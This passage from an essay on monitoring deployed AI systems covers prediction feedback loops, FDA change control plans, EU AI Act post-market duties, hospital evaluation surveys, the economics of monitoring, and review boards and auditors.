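With δ = 1, the predictions are 5, 8.75 and 11.6, and they eventually reach 20. A video worth five minutes would reach 10. Both final predictions are twice the videos' true values, but they rank the videos correctly. A platform can also estimate its own influence from three successive models. The prediction rose by 5 minutes and then by 3.75, a ratio of 0.75, and multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives 1.5.

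These results depend on conditions that many products don't meet. If prominence helps some videos more than others, the final order can be wrong. The theory also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, which fails when a bank rejects every applicant of a certain kind or police stop visiting a district.

### Rules for planned changes

An American manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorised medical device. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The agency's final guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

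- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including how the manufacturer will inform users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Under a plan of this kind, a manufacturer chooses its standard of success before it sees the results, but it still has to choose the right one. If it tests an updated model on records that the old version has influenced, a worse model could pass. A test of accuracy alone would also miss an update that confuses experienced users. A careful plan would include cases that the system hasn't affected and a trial with people who know the old version.

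Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including from the organisations that use it, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems, which would cover the kidney and death models in Vaid and colleagues' simulation. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Providers do not need a new assessment for changes they planned and documented at the original one.

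The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties, along with the duty to report incidents, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### How much monitoring takes place

Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, even though FDA guidance stresses monitoring in real use. The share of tools actually monitored may be different, because a company may monitor a product without having filed a plan, or file one and neglect it.

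Nong and colleagues (2025, Health Affairs) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested it for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to have run these tests, which leaves patients at poorer hospitals with less protection. The figures were higher in a federal survey for 2024, where about four-fifths of hospitals using predictive models checked accuracy and about three-quarters checked for bias. Both surveys relied on hospitals' descriptions of their own work, and a single check before launch could count as an evaluation.

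Rao and colleagues describe why organisations do less than they agree is necessary. Monitoring takes money and computing power, and costs more when people have to review the output. Qualified staff are hard to find. One workshop participant said an organisation could take months to approve even a field study exempt from the rules on human-subjects research. Vendors release new features faster than their customers can check them, and customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", in which people study whatever they already have data on. A team may therefore spend its budget measuring server speed and clicks and never find out whether the system's advice was right.

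### Is this work a luxury?

In Communications of the ACM, Shneiderman reports the objection that innovation moves too fast for most software teams to adopt such practices. He replies that companies now release partly tested software, and that changing this would make products safer and more reliable. He writes that audit trails take effort at first but are worth it because they reduce injuries, damage and costs. He gives no figures for the saving.

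Whether monitoring is worthwhile for a company depends on who pays for failures. Suppose monitoring costs a company $200,000 a year and halves a 2% annual risk of a failure that does $20 million of damage. It prevents an average of $200,000 of damage a year, so it just pays for itself. But if three-quarters of the damage falls on patients whom the company never compensates, the company saves only $50,000 a year. Shneiderman's appeal to lower costs will then not persuade its managers, even though monitoring still spares patients an average of $150,000 of damage a year.

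Shneiderman's proposals for the wider industry offer a better answer, because liability and insurance can make the company pay for more of the damage. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021) describes a plan by Gregory Falco, Shneiderman and others in which insurers would charge less for self-driving cars with documented safety records, and courts would clarify who is responsible for failures. Insurers would need reliable data from companies to estimate the risk and set these prices.

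Another weakness of the objection is that monitoring need not be all or nothing. Many teams that could never afford a clinical trial can check a random sample of 200 cases a month. Spending on monitoring should rise with the harm the system could do.

### Review boards and outside auditors

Shneiderman models his internal review boards on hospital review boards, whose monthly meetings, he says, can greatly improve patient safety. He adds that Google, Microsoft and Facebook have set up internal review processes for AI. But the existence of a process is weak evidence that it works. OpenAI had one and released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. A board is more likely to make a difference if it can delay a release, hears from people who work with users, and records whether each change it ordered was made and had the intended effect.

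An internal board still answers to the company's managers. Shneiderman acknowledges the concern that short-term schedules and budgets will make companies' commitment to safety "modest and fleeting". He suggests annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how anyone could trust internal checks on compliance when so many failures occur.

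Shneiderman wants accounting firms to provide the outside checks, and expects companies to be more likely to follow their advice because the firms work closely with internal audit committees. But a close relationship can also compromise an auditor's independence. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed the company in 2001. Auditors of AI would need rules like those the United States has since adopted, which restrict the consulting work that auditors may do for the companies they audit and give a public body the job of overseeing auditors.

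Auditors would also need standards to audit against. Financial auditors compare a company's books with detailed accounting standards, but Rao and colleagues found no agreed standards for monitoring deployed AI. Until these exist, an auditor can still check whether the company labels a random sample of cases, whether it has turned known failures into tests, and whether it measured the results of its last change.

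Outsiders a company does not pay can also be effective. Shneiderman credits the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, with getting large companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years. The group could test those products from outside, but an auditor who wants to know whether a hospital's model has damaged its own training data needs the hospital's records, and therefore a contract or law that gives access to them.
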